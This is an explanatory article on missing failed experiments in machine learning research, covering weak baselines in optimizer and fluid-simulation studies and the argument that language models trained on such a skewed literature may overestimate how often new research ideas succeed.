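# Missing failed experiments in the machine learning literature and the judgment of AI research assistants

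## What machine learning papers report and what they leave out

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which researchers build programs that improve at a task by fitting themselves to data. Most papers in the field describe a new method and report that it scores higher than earlier ones on standard test problems, called benchmarks. Researchers also try many ideas that do not score higher, but they seldom publish those results, so scientists have long repeated failures they had no way of reading about. The missing results may also affect the judgment of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn much of what they know about research from published papers. Laboratories use these models to propose ideas, write code and choose which experiments to run, and a model that has learned mainly from successes may overestimate how often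 new ideas work.

### From first idea to printed paper

Suppose a doctoral student wants to improve a program that sorts photographs into categories. Over a spring she tries six ideas. Five of them bring no improvement on the usual benchmark within a week or two, so she drops them, leaving only some log files on a university server. According to Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, researchers commonly abandon a method quickly when it cannot beat the best existing one, because they are unlikely to get it published.

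The sixth idea is a training procedure with a new loss function, the formula that scores the program's errors while it learns, and a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large a step the program takes with each correction. To show that the procedure helps, the student needs a baseline, an existing method to compare it with. She runs the standard procedure with its recommended settings, and it sorts 90.0% of the test photographs correctly. Hers gets 89.6%. She then tunes her procedure by changing the learning rate, the length of training and a few other settings, and keeping whatever helps. The best of forty combinations reaches 91.0%. If she had also tried forty combinations for the baseline, it might have reached 90.7%, which would have removed most of her gain. A weak baseline is one that someone has set up or tuned with too little care.

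She then runs ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Without the new schedule, accuracy falls to 90.1%. Without the new loss function, it stays at 91.0%, so the loss function didn't help. She can report this result, or she can leave out the loss function and describe the schedule as if it were the only change she had planned. Leaving it out makes the paper cleaner, but readers will never learn that the loss function failed.

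The draft then goes to reviewers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. A rejected paper often appears later at another conference, but usually without the criticism that it received. Under the main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the organisers publish the reviews of accepted papers. Authors have two weeks to choose to make a rejected paper public under their own names, and few have much reason to advertise a rejection.

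### How the final settings hide the search

Of the forty combinations, the printed paper reports only the winner, in a single line that gives the learning rate and the other values. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) calls this way of working "grad student descent", a joke then current in the field that plays on gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. A researcher starts from a baseline or the current best method, modifies it by trial and error without a firm hypothesis, keeps going in whatever direction brings a small gain, and stops at a publishable number. The researcher comes up with the explanation afterwards, which is why the title uses "HARK", short for hypothesizing after the results are known.

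This favours the new method even if nobody cheats. The student knows her own procedure well, so when it scores badly she assumes something is wrong and tries to fix it, but she has no reason to investigate when the baseline scores badly. A high score for the new method also helps her career because, as Karl and colleagues argue, reviewers have come to use measured performance as a stand-in for the vaguer qualities they are supposed to judge, such as significance. Gencoglu and colleagues include poorly implemented baselines in their list of misleading comparisons, and a later review of machine learning for fluid simulation found weak baselines behind most of the claimed gains.

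A long search can also produce an apparent gain by chance. Two runs of the same program with the same settings give slightly different scores, because training starts from random numbers. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and none of the forty settings is really better than any other. The highest of forty independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the student's best run will beat the average run by about 0.65 points on average. A baseline that she ran only once has no such advantage. The expected gain is 0.46 points with ten tries and 0.75 with a hundred. Readers can make a rough allowance for this only if they know the number of tries as well as the winning settings.

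The standard remedy is to choose the settings on one set of data and report the score on another that played no part in the choice. Gencoglu and colleagues suspect that most research in effect uses the test data for both purposes, though they have no count to support this. The size of the noise is a concern in a field that advances by small improvements. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions, public contests in building predictive models, which found that the winners' reported gains were in several cases smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

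### Two situations under one name

Karl and colleagues define "negative result" more exactly than the loose sense used so far, which was anything that did not work. They start from a null hypothesis, the default claim that an experiment tries to overturn. In machine learning this is usually the claim that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if the experiment overturns that claim and negative if it does not. A negative result therefore applies only to the problems and settings tested, and does not show how the method would do on others.

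The definition covers the student's five dropped ideas, where a new method fails to beat its rivals. Karl and colleagues also count a result as negative when a trusted method does worse than expected, either because a second team cannot reproduce the original result or because someone finds conditions under which the method fails. Their best-known example is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The signal that corrects such a network shrinks as it passes back through many steps, so the network has trouble learning connections between distant parts of the sequence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network of 1997 to overcome this weakness.

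Karl and colleagues believe that failures of known methods are better regarded than failures of new ones, and that authors publish them more often. They give no figures, but the reasons are fairly clear. A known method, unlike a new one, has users who need to know when it fails and a reputation that makes its failure surprising. Other groups have also made it work somewhere, so a programming error is a less likely explanation when it fails elsewhere. When a new method fails, readers cannot easily tell whether the idea or the implementation was bad. Even so, papers that retest old methods are rare. Karl and colleagues point out that anyone with the time to re-implement existing methods could propose a new one instead and have a much better chance of publication.

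### Counting the file drawer

The file drawer is the usual name for finished or abandoned work that nobody published, most often because it failed. The name comes from a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. Publication bias is the related tendency for a study's result to affect its chance of being published. Both are hard to measure because calculating the share of experiments that go missing requires a list of all the experiments, which machine learning doesn't have. The best counts come from social science.

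In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 studies conducted between 2002 and 2012 through a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, against 20% of those with null results, in which all or most of the hypotheses had failed. The gap arose mainly because researchers did not write up their null results, rather than because journals rejected them. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result had no significant relationship with publication. Franco and colleagues also classified 26 detailed emails from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen of these researchers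 believed that a null result had no chance of publication, although some of them found their results interesting.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format some journals offer in which reviewers judge a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Missing failures may not explain the whole gap, because authors choose the format and may choose it for hypotheses they already doubt.

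Both studies concern social science, so neither percentage applies directly to machine learning, but one might guess that a larger share of experiments goes unreported there. Franco and colleagues argue that their own figure is unlikely to overstate the problem, since the researchers they studied had competed for access to an expensive survey and had every reason to publish the results. Many machine learning experiments take only an afternoon on a shared computer, and a researcher loses little by forgetting one. But such a short test is hardly a study in Franco's sense, and counting every one would give a very large number that would be hard to interpret.

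### Outlets for failures

Some machine learning researchers have tried to create venues for failed experiments. The longest-running are workshops, small meetings that usually take place alongside a large conference. The organisers of the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) series write that "there is more to machine learning research than tables with bold numbers", where bold usually marks the best score. The series met in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations to discuss the shortcomings of language models (ICLR, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*). Its next meeting, on failures of AI in biology, is due at NeurIPS on 11 December 2026. It is one of 102 workshops accepted for the conference (NeurIPS, 2026).

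Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which accepts papers of up to four pages. For 2026, its organisers invited researchers with accepted papers to nominate the work that had reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss the failure. The 2025 programme included, for example, "Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer". Karl and colleagues mention two other ventures that faded: an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning that had seen little activity in recent years, and a special issue on unexpected results that had no successor.

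In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a permanent conference track for papers that correct earlier ones. NeurIPS introduced two measures for its 2026 meeting that partly do this, including a track for reproducibility studies, which test whether published claims hold up. NeurIPS expressly welcomes failures to reproduce as well as confirmations, but the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first have accepted the paper (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*). The track accepted 16 papers (*MLRC 2026* announcement), compared with 5,290 in the main track a year earlier.

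The other new feature is a paper type called "Negative Results." Authors submitting to the main track in 2026 had to choose one of five types, and NeurIPS (2026) warned that the bar for significance and originality in this one is high. It gives two papers as models. One proves that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other showed that the accepted explanations of why learning programs cope with new data do not account for neural networks. Both are celebrated papers that overturned something people believed, and neither reports a new method that failed to beat the old ones. The reproducibility track doesn't cover such failures either, because it deals with published methods. The student still has few places beyond the workshops to report the five dropped ideas.

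### The case against publishing every failure

Researchers have had some sensible reasons to leave failed experiments in the file drawer. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, calls this triage, because it made sense for communities to share what worked as long as finding a record of a failure took more work than trying the idea again. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, reports a related worry, the "cluttered office", in which good papers get lost among bad ones. He also distinguishes a negative result from no result. An experiment spoiled by a faulty measurement or a missing control gives no information about the idea. Some genuine failures are also too trivial to publish, such as Borji's example of a network that does not settle on a solution because someone trained it for 10 passes through the data when it needed 100. Lee wants far more failures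 published, but he also thinks that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than the present silence.

Karl and colleagues answer several objections to publishing negative results. One is that negative results would lower the quality of the literature. They concede that the average paper with an improvement is likely to have more impact than the average paper without one, but they compare a reviewer who judges by performance alone to a prediction program that relies on one noisy measurement and ignores the rest. They do not want negative results to make up most of what is published. Another objection is that a failure has limited value because it may only reflect poor tuning or a bug. They reply that a success may equally reflect lucky settings or hand-picked data, and that careful experimental work addresses both problems.

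That reply seems only partly right. One honest success shows that a method can work, but a failure shows only that it did not work with the settings somebody tried, so researchers who report a failure must try a wider range of settings before readers can conclude much about the method. The reply does establish that a failure reported with its settings is informative about those settings, which is more than the literature offers now.

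Another objection is that journals and conferences would favour some negative results over others. Karl and colleagues answer that journals and conferences already do this with positive results. That is true, but they seem not to notice how much it weakens their case. Their own criteria for accepting a paper about a new method that failed include that the failure should be surprising and analysed in depth. Those criteria are sensible for a journal that wants to interest its readers, but they would exclude the many unsurprising failures. Researchers would need those failures to estimate the base rate of success, which is the share of all ideas tried, published or not, that work.

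Reforms to peer review have a similar limit. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that reviewers accept a paper based on its hypothesis and experimental design before the experiments are run, much as in a Registered Report. Karl and colleagues suggest a first round of review in which reviewers don't see the results. Either scheme would help researchers who intend to submit a failed experiment, but most of the null results that Franco and colleagues traced were never written up.

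### Where failures do appear

Language models learn about research from computer code, web forums and other public text as well as from papers, and people are more candid outside papers about what went wrong. A program's version history can preserve a change that someone made and then reversed. On an issue tracker, where users report software faults, a user may complain that the released code does not reach the accuracy reported in the paper, and an author may reply with a setting that the paper omitted. People ask on forums why a training run collapsed. In peer reviews, which some conferences publish, reviewers point out weak baselines and missing ablations.

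A few authors also report failures in otherwise successful papers. Karl and colleagues single out Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi's influential 2018 paper on detecting objects in images, which has a section on modifications that did not help. The organisers of a 2022 contest to count wild animals in sequences of photographs from automatic cameras similarly encouraged entrants to report surprising negative results.

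This material is useful but uneven. A bug report usually describes a symptom and perhaps a fix, but seldom includes a measured comparison with a baseline. Rejections are ambiguous too. Lee notes that reviewers may have rejected a paper because its methods were flawed or because a sound experiment did not support its hypothesis, and the lesson differs in the two cases. Issue trackers are also selective, since they mostly cover code that somebody thought good enough to release. The student's five dropped ideas will not appear in any of these places unless she releases the code she tried them in.

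## Published gains that were checked again: optimizers and fluid simulation

The student with the untuned baseline was a made-up example, but two groups of researchers have repeated comparisons from real published work more carefully. One group studied optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network while it trains. The other studied programs that use machine learning to simulate fluids. Papers in both fields typically report how many times faster a new method is than the standard one, so other researchers can measure the speedup again.

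### What an optimizer does

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step a program computes the loss on a batch of text, along with the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into an adjustment. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter w: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then computes

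new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are usually large. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, and λ sets how hard. Whoever runs the training has to choose η, λ, the batch size, the speed at which the averages forget old gradients, and the length of the warmup, an opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero.

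A faster optimizer would save a great deal of money, and many papers have announced one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lists the speedups over AdamW that these papers claimed: 1.4 times for SOAP, 2 times for Sophia, MARS, Muon and several others, and 3 times for DION. Yet developers of large models had mostly stayed with AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the comparisons used poor settings for AdamW, or covered only small models trained on small amounts of data.

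### Tuning every optimizer equally

They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter and is named after a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing.

In the first of three tuning phases, Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer on six combinations of model size and data. They changed one setting at a time, tried a grid of values for it, and kept a new value only if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change helped. For AdamW on one of the smaller models, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263.

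That search took too much compute to repeat for larger runs, but it showed which settings had best values that changed with model size or the amount of data. AdamW had four of these and Muon only one, the learning rate. The second phase tuned just these settings in six more combinations. In the third, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts each setting's best value from model size and the amount of data, and used it for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

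To express a result as a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at each model size, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β, where D is the number of training tokens. If another optimizer reaches some loss with D₁ tokens, and AdamW needs D₂ tokens to reach the same loss according to the curve, the speedup is D₂/D₁.

Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW disappeared. Several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as fully tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In the runs at that size with the most training data, AdamW finished with a loss of 2.752 and Muon with 2.748. AdamW averaged 67.2 on ten tests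 of language and reasoning, and Muon averaged 67.0.

Wen and colleagues also traced the sources of individual claims. The Sophia paper had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not shuffle the training text properly, which made higher rates unstable. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. The first version of the MARS paper included a test in which a higher learning rate greatly improved AdamW. The SOAP paper was one of the few that had tuned its baseline separately, and its claim held up best. Its published speedup was 1.4 times, and the new tests found 1.2 to 1.3 times on the two middle model sizes. This is a rough check on the explanation that weak baselines inflated the published gains, since a gain measured against a stronger baseline should shrink least.

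### How a weak baseline creates a speedup

The search at 1.2 billion parameters provides figures for a worked example. Tuned AdamW reached a loss of 2.905 with 24 billion tokens. If somebody copied it, gave it a new name, and compared it with an AdamW baseline that had one wrong setting, the "new" method would have no advantage over properly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues measured the loss of each faulty baseline below, and the token counts come from the curve they fitted to AdamW's results.

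| Fault in the baseline | Its loss after 24 billion tokens | Tokens the renamed AdamW needs to match it | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate twice as high | 2.916 | 21 billion | 1.1 times |
| No weight decay | 2.946 | 16 billion | 1.5 times |
| Batch four times as large | 2.985 | 11 billion | 2.2 times |

The worst of these baselines has a loss less than 3% above the tuned one's, so a reader would be unlikely to notice a problem. The apparent speedup is large because loss falls very slowly as training gets longer, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in training tokens. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

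The same sensitivity limits what the small remaining gain can show. A learning rate off by a factor of two produces an apparent speedup of 1.1 times, about as large as Muon's whole measured advantage at this size. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW. The difference from their published formulas is about 0.002, less than the typical error of either formula (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon), so the prediction is closer to a tie.

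### What survived

The methods that did best treat a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter separately. Muon takes the running average of a layer's gradient matrix and splits it into independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ). It then discards the strengths and keeps approximately UVᵀ, so that the update is equally large in every direction. SOAP and the older Shampoo also work with whole matrices. On models of up to 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.3 times for this family, compared with an average of less than 1.2 times for tuned methods that work parameter by parameter.

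Other evidence also favours matrix methods. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model with about a trillion parameters, trained it with a variant of Muon. This shows that the method works at full scale, but without a matching AdamW run we can't tell how much it saved. A public competition called AlgoPerf tested training algorithms on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation, with fixed tuning rules and identical hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Shampoo won the main contest and trained about 28% faster on average than the organisers' baseline, a close relative of AdamW. The competition measured elapsed time, which is a harder test for these methods than counting tokens because the matrix calculations slow down every step. Wen and colleagues estimate that this slowdown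 is under 10% with good programming. A slowdown close to 10% would cancel most of a gain of 1.1 times.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for which they trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, MARS and AdEMAMix (AdamW plus a slow-moving average of old gradients) beat Muon. The ranking also depended on training length and batch size. Many methods beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW caught up with several of them as training went on. MARS did badly with small batches and well with large ones. Muon improved a great deal when Semenov and colleagues applied weight decay to all of its parameters, which the basic version does not do.

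Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. MARS and AdEMAMix smooth out gradient noise, which is greater with small batches. For the larger runs, where the batch sizes were more similar, they point to learning rates that Semenov and colleagues had carried over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, had not retuned. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement. Two careful teams set out to remove unequal tuning and still disagree about who tuned properly.

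Qiu and colleagues raise the same objection to the finding that the gain shrinks on larger models. They argue that researchers had scaled up the matrix methods' settings wrongly, and they derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times faster than well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the speedup quickly vanished.

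The appendix of Wen and colleagues makes this objection harder to dismiss. At 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens, they report twenty settings for AdamW, two for Muon and one for SOAP. SOAP's single run ended at a loss of 2.940, clearly worse than AdamW. With twice the data SOAP was ahead, so its predicted settings may have been poor for the shorter run. Wen and colleagues had already seen a smaller decline in the gain, from 1.4 to about 1.3 times, among models they tuned directly, and the objection explains less of that decline. The gain at around a billion parameters is therefore unsettled, but probably between 1.1 and 1.4 times.

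Tests outside ordinary language models gave similar results. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with six rivals on four tasks using diffusion models, which learn to restore text, molecules or images corrupted with noise. Each optimizer got 50 or 100 tuning trials per task, then three full training runs with its best settings. AdamW clearly lost on two of the four tasks. The margins on one were 0.3% or less, but on the other, a collection of news sentences, Muon reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from AdamW's 68.2 to 61.6. Across all 24 comparisons, the rivals clearly won 6, tied 4 and lost 14, including one task on which the optimizer Lion failed to train in two of its three runs. Researchers knew about all six rivals because each had earlier beaten AdamW or a similar baseline.

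Two recent surveys draw cautious conclusions from this literature. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) points out that the papers differ in model size, data, batch size, hardware and tuning effort all at once, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to the optimizer. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) accepts the matrix methods as a real advance but finds no general replacement for AdamW that is twice as fast. It also notes that "faster" may refer to tokens, arithmetic operations or elapsed time, and that a method can be faster by one measure and slower by another.

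### Simulating fluids

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate the rate of change at each point to conditions nearby. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get a good enough answer much faster.

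McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, asked whether the published comparisons were fair. They required that the network and the solver be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the solver be efficient for the equation being solved. The first requirement matters because researchers usually generate training data with a very fine grid. If the network is less accurate than that data, it should be compared with the same solver on a coarser grid, which runs far faster. Without this requirement, they point out, a method could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The renamed AdamW also appeared faster than itself, but by at most 2.2 times.

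They searched the publications of 258 authors in the field and everything that cited two key articles, up to April 2023. From the resulting 358 candidates, they kept the 82 articles that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed or computing needs with those of a standard solver. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that the network outperformed the solver, 4 claimed that it underperformed, and 2 reported mixed or similar results. Among the 76 articles claiming better performance, 60 (79%) did not meet at least one of the two conditions for a fair comparison, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

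These verdicts depend on the judgment of McGreivy and Hakim, two specialists in conventional simulation who might be expected to favour conventional solvers. As precautions, they counted a comparison as fair when they were unsure, published their reasons for every article and wrote to each article's authors. They received 15 replies covering 23 articles. Seven respondents agreed and suggested improvements, two supplied further information and six disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of the 76 entries as a result.

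McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven of them, the standard solver outperformed the machine learning method. One network had been 12 times faster than its original baseline but was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. The most cited article in the review had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times. Its network took 0.005 seconds where a solver on a 256-by-256 grid took 2.2 seconds, but the network was much less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim matched its accuracy with another standard method on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which reduced the network's speed advantage to 7 times. That is still a useful gain, though the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop's ordinary processor. Seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because they mostly picked well-known articles on simple one- and two-dimensional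 problems.

Researchers who had reported speedups of 40 to 80 times later repeated the test with a better solver. The solver beat a similar network, and the researchers published this loss, one of 4 among the 82 articles. This fits Karl and colleagues' suggestion that authors find it easier to publish the failure of a known method than of a new one.

### Evidence that losses go unreported

The 93% share of claimed wins is suspicious if standard solvers do better in most of the re-run comparisons, but weak baselines alone could produce it. So McGreivy and Hakim looked for direct signs that researchers leave out unfavorable results. Some articles gave running times for some equations but not others. Three compared the network with a weak solver in the abstract and with a stronger one later in the article. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported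 only good results, 12 reported both good and bad, and none reported only bad.

In another test, McGreivy and Hakim looked at physics-informed neural networks, which almost everybody in the field knows to be slow. Such a network learns the solution of a single equation by training until its output satisfies that equation. This usually takes hours or days, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. They collected 60 articles that used these networks on fluid problems and compared their accuracy with that of a standard solver. The articles' authors had run both programs, so they must have noticed the difference in speed. Only 5 of the 60 articles (8%) mentioned it in the abstract, and 7 (12%) mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 (80%) put the speed comparison in the abstract.

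The contrast between 80% and 8% is weaker than it looks. Articles had to compare speeds somewhere to be included in the group of 76, but not in the group of 60. Only 7 of the 60 slow-network articles compared speeds, and 5 of those put the comparison in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. McGreivy and Hakim also removed eight articles from the slow-network group because they claimed to beat standard solvers. Still, 53 of the 60 articles didn't report that their networks were slower than standard solvers, which their authors almost certainly knew. Some may have thought this too well known to repeat, but a newcomer who read only those articles would not learn it. McGreivy and Hakim describe their case as evidence of underreporting, not proof.

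### Inflated gains and missing failures

The two studies reveal two distortions, inflated gains and missing failures. Anyone can correct an inflated gain by finding the paper and tuning the baseline, as both teams did. The correction left a smaller gain for Muon and turned a win into a loss in seven of the ten fluid comparisons. Nobody can re-run an experiment without knowing that it took place, so missing failures show up only indirectly, in an implausibly high share of wins or in a known weakness that authors don't mention.

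Weak baselines and unpublished failures also need different remedies. If every author tuned baselines properly, the published speedups would shrink, but the dropped ideas would remain unpublished. Even more ideas might go unpublished, because some methods that now appear to win would no longer have a publishable result. Publishing all failures would not correct the speedups that depend on a badly tuned AdamW.

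Neither study can show what share of all ideas fail, because Wen and colleagues chose ten rival optimizers that were already well known or represented a family of methods, and McGreivy and Hakim began with published articles. If all 76 claimed wins were real and researchers had also tried and abandoned 70 other networks for fluid problems, about half of all attempts would have succeeded. If they had abandoned 700, the figure would be about 10%. The 82 published articles would be the same in either case. Correcting the weak baselines would lower both percentages, but it would not show how many networks were abandoned.

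A competition comes somewhat closer, because the organisers have a list of entries before they know the results. The AlgoPerf results of Kasimbeg and colleagues include fifteen entries besides the baselines, in two contests with different tuning rules. Five of ten entries beat the baseline in one contest, and one of five did in the other. These results include the methods that lost, which conference papers rarely report. But the teams entered only methods they had finished and believed in, so the list leaves out whatever they tried and dropped before the deadline.

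## The argument that language models inherit the gap

A language model trained on the fluid-simulation articles learns nothing about networks that researchers tried and abandoned, so it may overestimate how often new ones succeed. In April 2026, Lee made this argument about science in general. Two months later, *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) extended it to systems that automate whole research projects. Neither paper includes an experiment.

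### From skewed text to skewed estimates

The argument starts from the high share of positive results in published papers. Lee cites a count of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007, in which that share peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so the model learns the patterns common there. In machine learning papers, a claim of better results usually follows the description of a new method. If someone asks the model whether an untried method will work, it may follow this pattern and overestimate the chance of success. A researcher who relies on the answer then spends time and computing on ideas that fail.

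Human researchers read the same papers, but they also remember their own failures and hear about other people's. Lee thinks senior scientists are valuable because of this experience, though he admits that written records of failure may not help a language model in the same way.

Chauhan discusses "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and use a language model to judge the results. A search for text that resembles a hypothesis tends to find abstracts that support it, since reports of null results often use different wording. The model that summarises these abstracts may understate doubts, and the model that judges the summary may favour confident and novel claims. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that people who have just exerted self-control have less of it left for the next task. Many early experiments supported the theory, but a large 2016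 study across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion without inventing any facts or citations.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a model's training text to its judgment of a new idea. A model can predict that a paper will report an improvement without predicting that the idea will work. Its training text also includes failed replications, complaints on forums and a large literature about publication bias.

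### A thousand invented methods

An invented example shows how large the skew could be. Suppose researchers try 1,000 methods, of which 100 help. Their tests detect 90 of these 100 and wrongly pass 135 of the other 900. The researchers then publish 80% of their positive results and 5% of their negative ones.

| | All tests | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 225 | 180 |
| Negative results | 775 | about 39 |
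| Share positive | 22.5% | about 82% |

Anyone who took the published results at face value would think that about 82% of methods help, when only 10% do. Only 72 of the 180 published successes come from methods that help.

The main objection to Lee and Chauhan is that this skew is well known, so a reader can correct for it. Someone who knows the two publication rates can divide the 180 published positive results by 0.80 and the 39 published negative ones by 0.05 to recover the original 225 positive and roughly 775 negative results, a positive share of 22.5%. A reader who also knows the tests' error rates can work out that 10% of the methods truly help. A language model's training data also includes writing about publication bias, so the model could in principle make the same correction.

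In practice nobody knows these rates for machine learning, and the estimate depends heavily on them. A reader who assumed that researchers publish 10% of negative results, instead of 5%, would estimate the share of positive results at 37%, while one who assumed 2% would estimate it at 10%. Even a rough correction would still be far closer to the truth than 82%, so a skewed literature does not have to produce a badly skewed estimate.

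But the correction cannot recover which ideas failed. The reader can work out that there were about 775 negative results, but can look up only 39 of them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about laboratory science, arguing that no amount of further training on published papers can recover its missing failures. In the paper's example, several groups searching for better battery materials screen the same family of compounds and drop it without publishing, so a model trained on published papers has no record of their attempts.

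### Base rate, ranking and size

A model that predicts research results can make three errors, and the correction above deals with only one of them. It may have the wrong base rate, so that its probabilities are too high on average. It may rank bad ideas above good ones. Or it may misjudge the size of an effect, for example by predicting a gain of three percentage points when the real gain is one.

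These errors can occur separately. If a model overestimates every idea's chance of success by 20 percentage points, its ranking is unaffected, and a laboratory that can run ten experiments will choose the same ten. The overestimate will mislead the laboratory when it decides whether those ten are worth running. A model can also have the right base rate but be useless for choosing between ideas, if it gives all of them a 10% chance.

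Publication bias could cause any of these errors. It directly raises the apparent base rate, and it can inflate effect sizes because exaggerated gains, like those claimed for Muon, are easier to publish.

The effect on ranking depends on whether researchers are equally selective about every kind of idea. Suppose half of the 1,000 invented methods change the optimizer and half change the training data, and 30% of the optimizer tests and 15% of the data tests are positive. With the same publication rates as before, 87% of the published optimizer results and 74% of the published data results are positive, so the order is still right. Now suppose failed optimizers interest more people, and researchers publish 15% of those failures instead of 5%. The positive share of published optimizer results drops to 70%, below the figure for data. A reader who trusted the published shares would now prefer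 data changes, which succeed half as often. Knowing about publication bias in general would not be enough to fix the ranking, because the correction requires a separate publication rate for each kind of idea.

### The null result gap

Chauhan tries to measure the distortion with a quantity called the null result gap:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful, given that it is published) − Pr(the hypothesis is true, given that it is published)

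For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015 confirmed about 36% of them, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three figures as orders of magnitude. Another reason to treat the figures as rough is that a failed replication does not prove the original hypothesis false.

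Chauhan did not estimate the gap for machine learning. Chauhan chose fields with unusually good replication records and accepts that the gap may be much smaller in some others, such as mathematics and parts of engineering. McGreivy and Hakim's ten hand-picked comparisons cannot provide an estimate for machine learning.

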